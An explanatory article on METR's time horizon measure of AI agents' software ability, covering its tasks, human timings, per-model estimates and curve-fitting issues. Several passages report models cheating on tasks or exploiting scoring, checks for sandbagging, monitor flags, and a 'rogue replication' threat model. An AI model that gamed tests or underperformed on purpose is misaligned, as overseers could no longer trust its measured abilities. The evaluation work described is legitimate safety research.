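# METR's time horizon estimates for frontier AI models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and the later Codex models

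## What a time horizon measures

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses whether they could do serious harm. Since March 2025 it has summarized a model's ability at software work in a single figure, the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. METR estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it has roughly an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person that long.

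Most of these figures are for models that were already public. METR has also tested some models in pre-deployment evaluations, in which a developer gives outsiders access to a model before its release so they can look for dangerous abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes one such evaluation of GPT-5, meant to assess the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from that model or its near successors. METR (2025) did the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, before its release in November 2025.

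### A common scale for weak and strong models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to get around a problem with benchmarks, the standard test sets of AI research. The questions in a benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, so early models fail nearly all of them and later models pass nearly all of them, after which its scores no longer distinguish between models. No single benchmark could place GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, on the same scale as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic that can write and run programs. The time a task takes a person can serve as that scale, because it can be measured for both a three-second question and a day-long project.

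In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein argues for measuring a task's difficulty by time. Benchmark designers usually make a test harder by picking questions that fewer people can answer. By that standard models already looked brilliant, since they solved olympiad mathematics, yet they struggled with tasks not much harder than booking a flight. Rein wants to set rare expertise aside and measure how long a task takes people who already have the relevant skills, which may be closer to counting the steps it requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as someone else multiplies two two-digit numbers, though the equation is in some sense harder. Rein conceded that his answer was partly speculative.

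The measure predicts results fairly well. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Tasks of the same length still differed a good deal in difficulty for the models.

Strictly speaking, METR tests agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold. A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs the scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, feeds back results and lets it continue over many steps. With the basic scaffold in the 2025 paper, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

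The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which a curve fitted to the agent's results gives it a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon uses the same curve but requires an 80% chance of success, so it is always shorter. In the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter.

### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. The largest, with 97 tasks, is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. An HCAST task consists of brief instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. The range is wide:

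- In a task of about 9 minutes, the agent has to find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation.
- A task of 56 minutes calls for a script that converts data from one format to another. Nobody states the conversion rules, so the agent must work them out from examples.
- An eight-hour task, a full working day, is to make a tool for testing stock trades run some 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of its functions.

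RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) contributes seven machine learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. In one, the agent gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) and has to restore as much of the model's performance as it can.

The remaining 66 tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In a typical one, the model sees four file names and picks the file that probably contains a password. METR wrote these tasks so that it could measure early models, because the HCAST tasks start at about a minute and GPT-3 failed every one it tried.

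In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its collection from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer suite with much longer tasks.

Nearly all the tasks in the suite are computer work. Rein says this is because the dangers METR worries about most depend on skill at software, cybersecurity and AI research, because AI companies concentrate on the same fields, and because it is much easier to write a program that checks code than one that judges a short story. Rein accepts that a test in the fields where developers try hardest will overstate what models can do elsewhere, but expects that training methods that work for software may carry over to other work.

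### How METR times people

METR pays people to do most of its tasks and times their attempts. These contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and microphones to catch cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. Kwa and colleagues count 558 contractor attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded.

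METR counts only successful human attempts towards a task's length. It dropped the failures partly because many had little to do with difficulty. The pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on, and some contractors lacked the right background. Excluding failures probably makes the ratings too short for long tasks, where more than half of the attempts often failed.

When several people succeeded at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If two people needed one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Completion times usually include a few very slow ones, which affect the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

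Researchers had no usable time from a successful human attempt on 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated the length from informal test runs and similar tasks. RE-Bench contractors had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for about that time. METR's own staff did the SWAA items in a web application that stops the clock when they answer, because the usual setup adds seconds of delay and some items take less than two seconds.

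These people are skilled, but they have never seen the code before and cannot draw on past conversations or on knowing how a particular team works. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters with a handful of real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. A maintainer, someone who looks after that code, fixed one of them in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Across the problems that both groups attempted, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The easiest problem for the maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes and the contractor 93. The three models tested failed it in all of about 30 runs. On this small sample, only the contractors' times were a reasonable guide to what models could do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of estimates, accordingly advises thinking of a two-hour task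 as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The same page describes how METR estimates a new model's time horizon. Staff first set up access to the model. For an unreleased model, this means setting up access controls and doing some debugging of unfamiliar software interfaces. If the model's weights are public, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because most of the tasks are secret and would lose their value if they leaked into the training data of later models.

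METR staff then tune the setup on a small development set, separate from the tasks used to estimate the time horizon. They watch how the model behaves, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures, which are caused by problems such as a missing tool rather than the model's own limits. This separation lowers the risk of fitting the scaffold to the test.

The agent then attempts each task in the test set six times, starting fresh each time, with limits on time and on how much text it may read and write. (The 2025 paper used about eight attempts.) The six attempts per task add up to roughly 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day, but METR restarts some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

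METR then reviews the runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and staff flag more by hand. Several people go through the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. They also check that the agent did not run out of its text allowance. METR fits the curve of success against human time only after this review, then calculates the horizon from the curve. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

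That work is one reason the published list has gaps. In May 2026 METR had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, all recent models from leading companies. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable systems.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not to how long the agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Combining short tasks does not make a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense in light of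 the earlier ones.

METR's chart covers software and AI research, so reading the figure as a measure of work in general is a bigger mistake. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes executives who changed strategy because they thought AI might replace whole departments, and enthusiasts who took the chart as a sign that machines would soon do most of what skilled people do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields and found that horizons rose at similar rates but from very different levels. They were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

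Even in software, most jobs are messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource that runs out. The average task had about 3 of the 16 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least 9. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional kind of messiness, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier tasks. More recent evidence also suggests that models do worse when no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful.

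The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon could mean that the agent passes every task of that length half the time, or that it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the others. METR's results for GPT-5 fall in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task would therefore have helped only on those with mixed results. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour job would want to know which kind of task it is, but they can't learn that from the time horizon. For work where errors are costly or hard to spot, METR says in its note on limitations that automation would be worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more, far above the 50% used for the horizon.

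## The reported estimates, model by model

Between April and November 2025, METR published reports on four releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. The longest estimated 50% time horizon rose over that period from just under an hour to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The *Evaluation reports* list on METR's website includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet (April 4), o3 and o4-mini (April 16), GPT-5 (August 7) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 19). METR labels all four reports as partnerships with the developer. The same year, it tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without company involvement. METR takes no payment for either kind of evaluation.

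A partnership means that the developer cooperated, but neither that nor the publication date shows whether METR had the model before the public did. METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, so even a figure from a confidential pre-release test comes out on launch day or later.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR published an estimate of around 50 minutes in March, when it introduced the time horizon, and a separate report on the model in April. Both figures therefore appeared after the model was publicly available. The partnership label doesn't show whether METR began testing before the release or how long it had to test, so the figure shouldn't count as a pre-release result.

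When METR listed its estimates again in January 2026, it put the model at 56 minutes on TH1, the original task suite, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 94 minutes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, cites METR for an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes.

METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon mainly as the latest point on a trend. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the same suite, about a tenth as long. METR concluded from its full set of models that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

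### o3 and o4-mini

METR tested OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini before their release on April 16, 2025. OpenAI summarized the test in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints, or versions saved before the final model. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and gave METR context for interpreting METR's results.

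The 50% horizon of o3 was about an hour and a half, and that of o4-mini was about 15 minutes shorter. OpenAI's summary has no intervals, but METR's January 2026 list gives o3 a range of 48 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes on TH1. The 80% horizon of o3 was about 20 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread where a user compared METR's published figures. By these figures, o3 could handle tasks 1.5 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could at 50% reliability, with no visible gain at 80%. I would not rely on the 80% comparison, since both figures are rounded and second-hand.

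METR concluded that both models were more capable than any other public model it had measured, and that they exceeded its projections from earlier trends. But it didn't think the results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

In remarks quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more work on bringing out the model's abilities to raise its scores. It also thought that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage risk. One reason, according to OpenAI's summary, is that an outsider who sees a model only after training can offer limited assurance about it. METR found nothing in o3's outputs to suggest sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, but outputs might not reveal it. Detecting it reliably would probably require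 access to the model's internal reasoning.

### GPT-5

METR also tested GPT-5 before release and published the result on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Unlike in April, METR could examine the model's reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer. An automated review of that text helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating on tasks.

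OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about things METR could not observe from outside. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, about 45 minutes longer than o3's. The previous highest 50% estimate was about 1 hour and 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4. In January 2026 METR listed GPT-5's TH1 estimate as 138 minutes, one minute more, with an interval of 68 minutes to 4 hours and 41 minutes. The 80% horizon was 26 minutes.

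METR's conclusion went further than the one it reached for o3, because it also covered models that did not yet exist. METR later restated the finding, saying that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risk through the automation of AI research or through "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain and keep the resources to run without human control. It defined incremental development as a gain no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, without important changes to the model's design or to what it can access. The low figure supported this conclusion, along with the reasoning review and OpenAI's answers.

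### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The fourth report is the one with the most detailed account of access. OpenAI gave METR its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and METR published its findings 15 days later. The main steps were:

- **November 4:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **November 5:** OpenAI opened a second connection to that checkpoint, through which METR could read the model's reasoning. METR sent OpenAI its list of questions the same day.
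- **November 7:** A newer checkpoint arrived, again with visible reasoning.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answered the most important questions.
- **November 11:** OpenAI told METR to treat the checkpoint of November 7 as final.
- **November 12:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- **November 14:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report.
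- **November 19:** METR published the report.

METR collected the report's results after the bug notice, except those the report clearly attributes to an early checkpoint. METR says the evaluation took two weeks. But the headline figure comes from runs in the last week before publication, and METR had a draft ready two days after the notice, so it had little time to investigate anything odd.

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes falls well inside that interval. The 80% horizon was around 30 minutes, with an interval of 9 to 80 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for GPT-5. Both point estimates were less than a fifth higher than those for GPT-5, which came out three and a half months earlier.

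METR called this an on-trend improvement and had other reasons to think the step was small. It gave the model two programming projects, a program that tells the user when and where to go stargazing and a text-based adventure game built to a specification. METR estimates that these would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and it graded the results by hand. Like GPT-5, the model failed all five attempts at each project, counting runs by an early checkpoint, though it got noticeably further than GPT-5 on one stargazing attempt. Benchmark scores that OpenAI shared also pointed to a mild improvement.

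METR concluded from this that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 for research automation and rogue replication. It extended the judgement to models OpenAI might develop in the following six months if the trend held, but could not rule out a sudden jump from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power. It did not assess whether the model's goals were aligned with its developers' or whether people could misuse it. It also left out sabotage inside AI companies, which it had examined for GPT-5, because it had come to think that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

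#### What METR could and could not check

The connection that showed the model's reasoning did not have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps none of the text sent to it. METR read 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, from two checkpoints. Thirty-one came from RE-Bench's machine learning tasks, and the other 50 came from scenarios designed to reveal harmful or deceptive behavior. An automated monitor flagged seven transcripts as possible sandbagging, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. The sample was small, and METR drew no confident conclusion from it. METR hoped to examine the reasoning across all its main runs in future evaluations.

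Other parts of the assessment depend on assurances from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not independently verify. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. The approval requirement is less of a concern for the horizon estimate than for the conclusions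 about risk, since METR is free to publish anything that depended only on access that later became public.

### Models measured since

METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 next and added it to its chart on December 19, 2025. The model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes on TH1, with an interval from 1 hour and 50 minutes to about 21 hours. In January 2026 METR introduced TH1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, and the same model's horizon on it was 5 hours and 20 minutes.

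In February METR added Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart. That month METR (2026) described even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the latest models already passed most of its tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally, because the task suite has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are educated guesses.

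GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in April. On May 8 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current suite. METR labels this entry "early". According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR updated the chart model by model until Claude Mythos, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has no point on it.

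Kinniment and colleagues reported the next measurements on November 20, 2026, for public models on the longer tasks of TH2. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology publication The Information in naming OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that can now complete tasks of about a work week. This figure is rounder than METR's earlier ones and has no interval.

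### The estimates in one table

The rows are in the order METR first reported the models. Each date is when METR published the figure, so a model tested in April 2025 can have a figure dated January 2026, when METR listed its TH1 and TH1.1 estimates side by side. "Charted" means the estimate is on METR's interactive chart, and its date is the day METR added it. The last column is about the model's first evaluation, and "Not stated" there means that neither METR's list of partnership reports nor its chart page mentions early access.

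| Model | Date of figure | Suite | 50% point estimate | 95% interval | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | Partnership, timing unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jan 2026 | TH1.1 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | Partnership, timing unclear |
| o3 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 1 h 34 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min | Yes |
| o3 | Jan 2026 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | Yes |
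| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | TH1 | about 1 h 15 min | – | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 1 h 26 min | 44 min to 2 h 24 min | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 | Jan 2026 | TH1.1 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 1 h 15 min | 38 min to 2 h 12 min | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 1 h 49 min | 48 min to 3 h 55 min | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 1 h 54 min | 56 min to 3 h 35 min | Not stated |
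| GPT-5 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Jan 2026 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 2 h 2 min | 59 min to 4 h 12 min | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | TH1 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | Yes, from Nov 4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min | Yes, from Nov 4 |
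| Claude Opus 4.5 | Jan 2026 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Jan 2026 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Feb 3, 2026 | TH1.1 | Charted | Charted | Not stated |
| GPT-5.2 | Feb 4, 2026 | TH1.1 | Charted | Charted | Not stated |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 20, 2026 | TH1.1 | Charted | Charted | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mar 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | Not stated |
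| GPT-5.4 | Apr 10, 2026 | TH1.1 | Charted | Charted | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apr 15, 2026 | TH1.1 | Charted | Charted | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 8, 2026 | TH1.1 | Charted; unreliable above 16 h | Charted | Not stated; entry labeled "early" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not on the TH1.1 chart | – | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nov 2026 | TH2 | about a work week | – | Not stated; tested as a public model |

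### One model, several figures

Many of these models have more than one published horizon, and o3 has unusually many. OpenAI rounded it to an hour and a half in April 2025, and the forum comparison that August used 92 minutes. METR's January 2026 list has 94 minutes for TH1 and 121 for TH1.1. METR also reran the TH1 tasks on different testing software and got 78 minutes. The highest of these estimates is more than 50% higher than the lowest. METR attributes the changes between suites mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

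Mixing suites can reverse the order of two models. GPT-5 has a horizon of 3 hours and 34 minutes on TH1.1, while the January 2026 list has only a TH1 figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours and 53 minutes. Comparing those two figures makes OpenAI's newer model look worse, but it is ahead by 35 minutes on TH1, where both models have a figure. On February 3, 2026, METR added a TH1.1 estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its chart, and that estimate can be compared with GPT-5's TH1.1 figure.

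Estimates for the same model can differ even on the same suite version. The two TH1 estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max differ by 11 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's TH1.1 estimate was about 14.5 hours in February 2026 and about 12 hours in early March. Between those two estimates, on March 3, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. METR (2026) found that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. The January figures in the table predate the correction, so the current chart may show somewhat lower values for models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

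Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians outside METR, recalculated the horizons of 26 models from METR's public data with a more flexible curve. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, their results fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. A full citation for o3 would therefore include the source, version and date, something like "121 minutes, METR, TH1.1, January 2026".

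## How pass and fail results become one number

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to passes and failures, so every attempt has to count as one or the other. Many tasks have only two outcomes. Others produce a graded score, such as how much faster a program runs, and for these METR sets a passing threshold meant to represent human performance. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the graded scores directly, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon from about one hour to nearly two. They thought this overstated what recent models can do, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 50% than to match human performance half the time.

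### The success curve

METR's formula for the success curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the predicted probability of success, t is the human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task's human time equals the horizon, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the slope.

The formula is easier to follow as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (h/t)^b, so each doubling of human time divides them by 2^b. If the slope b is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds. Going from one minute to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from one hour to two. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time.

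For each agent separately, METR finds the h and b that make the agent's actual results most probable, so adding a new model to the chart doesn't change the figures for older ones. Item response theory, the exam-scoring method that inspired METR's approach, estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability from the same answers, so one test taker's score can depend on how the others did. METR avoids this by basing a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans.

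The current suite's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. In the fit, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. METR's Alexander Barry found in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

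### The 80% horizon and a worked example

To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^b must be 1.25, so (t/h)^b is one quarter, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

For any other success rate p, replace the 1/4 with 1/p − 1.

The two horizons therefore determine the slope. In its November 2025 report, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 162 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, a ratio of 5.4. The slope is log 4 divided by log 5.4, or about 0.82. With that slope, the formula gives a predicted success rate of about 69% on a one-hour task and 29% on an eight-hour task.

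Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes isn't a sharp cutoff. The model should complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and about 30% of tasks that take a full working day. Because the decline is gradual, the horizon is much shorter at very high reliability. METR suggests a 98% success rate for work where errors have serious consequences, and on this curve the 98% horizon would be under a minute and a half. That figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

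Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have quite different curves. The table gives predicted success rates for three imaginary agents that all have a horizon of 162 minutes.

| Human time | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.82 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| 30 min | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| 1 h | 64% | 69% | 73% |
| 2 h 42 min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 h | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| 30 h | 19% | 12% | 8% |

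Real models have similar slopes. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizons are four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 1 and 0.77. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 12 hours at 50%, which gives it a flatter curve with a slope of about 0.6. The agent with a slope of 1 is the better choice for dependable help with half-hour tasks, but the one with a slope of 0.6 has a better chance of succeeding on a very long task.

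### Where the curve misses the results

The fitted curve can also differ considerably from the results it summarizes. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post by shash42 (2025), gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a fitted horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded almost 60% of the time (±15 percentage points) on tasks of one to two hours. The model failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Between 30 minutes and two hours, the curve ran below the 95% confidence intervals for the results. shash42 suspects that the model's 0% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks came from having only six samples in that range, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

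The formula predicts an agent's average success rate over tasks of a given length, not its success rate on any one task. GPT-5, for example, either always succeeded or always failed on many tasks near its horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, as the basic fit assumes, an agent's attempts would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of agent-task pairs. The actual figure is 83%, so extra attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would.

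The fit also treats all failures the same, whatever the reason for them. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to their human contractors and got a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early.

Finally, the formula treats t as exact, even when it is a single contractor's time or a researcher's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and METR had expected a change in that direction.

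### The regularization mistake

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software chose h and b by weighing how probable they were against a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a common way to avoid fitting noise by pulling parameters towards a safe default. Here the default was a slope of zero, which would mean that a task's length doesn't affect an agent's chance of success. There was no good reason to pull the curves in that direction, and the penalty made all of them slightly too flat.

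The penalty lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models and shortened it for weak ones. It applied only to the slope, so the software could still adjust h until the predicted successes, after weighting, added up to the observed total. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon. Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success on those tasks and raises it on the few longer ones, so the total is too low and the software lengthens the horizon to correct it. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so flattening makes the total too high and the software shortens the horizon. For models in between, the two effects roughly cancel. The 80% horizons were generally too low for all models, because a flatter curve drops to 80% at a shorter task length.

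The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but for earlier models Barry found a larger change in the 80% horizons. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the worked example predate the correction, so the model's true slope is probably a little steeper than 0.82.

Kwa and colleagues tested different penalty strengths in 2025 and found that the long-run trend barely changed. But the best models at the time passed only about half the tasks, and a penalty on the slope causes the least error at that pass rate. By early 2026 the best models passed most of the tasks, and the same penalty strength caused a noticeable error.

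### Why failing easy tasks can raise the horizon

Even with the penalty removed, the logistic curve fits easy tasks imperfectly. It predicts near-certain success on tasks much shorter than the horizon, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them.

Those failures have a large influence because of how the software scores a fit. For each failed attempt, it adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of failure that the curve predicted. The penalty is about 0.7 if the curve predicted an even chance, and about 6.9, ten times as much, if it predicted 99.9% success. A few surprising failures on short tasks therefore add a large penalty, and the easiest way to reduce it is to flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success on those tasks. The flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, and the suite has little data to correct this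 because none of its tasks are longer than 30 hours.

Barry measured the effect by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the edit only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon dropped substantially in this test, probably because it was the closest to the upper end of the task suite.

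### Other curves for the same results

The logistic curve is one of several possible choices, so Barry tried 11 alternatives on the same results. Some keep the logistic shape but change other assumptions. One version limits predicted success to 99.5% to allow for occasional mistakes on trivial tasks, an idea based on research on human error. Another keeps this limit and also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have similar results. A third gives all models the same slope.

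Other alternatives change the curve's shape. The Cauchy curve approaches certainty much more slowly than the logistic, so it gives failures on easy tasks a higher probability. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients or machines last, and treats an agent's failure at a task as a death. Barry also fitted two curves by minimizing squared errors, which reduces the influence of predictions close to 0% or 100%. The remaining four follow the data without assuming a formula. The simplest is a moving average of success on tasks of similar length.

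The choice of method matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, where reasonable methods give horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%. For recent models, most of these methods give lower 50% horizons than METR's, by up to 35%, and many give higher 80% horizons, by up to 100%. These estimates generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts. But METR's 50% figures for the newest models are towards the high end of what its own data support, and its 80% figures are towards the low end.

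Barry tested which curve predicts best by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest of a model's results and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. The logistic curve with one slope for all models had the lowest error on both measures, though several others came close, including the Weibull curve and METR's own. Barry also tried moving the models' individual slopes part of the way towards their average, and the closer they moved, the better the predictions became. This suggests that the differences between models' slopes are mostly noise.

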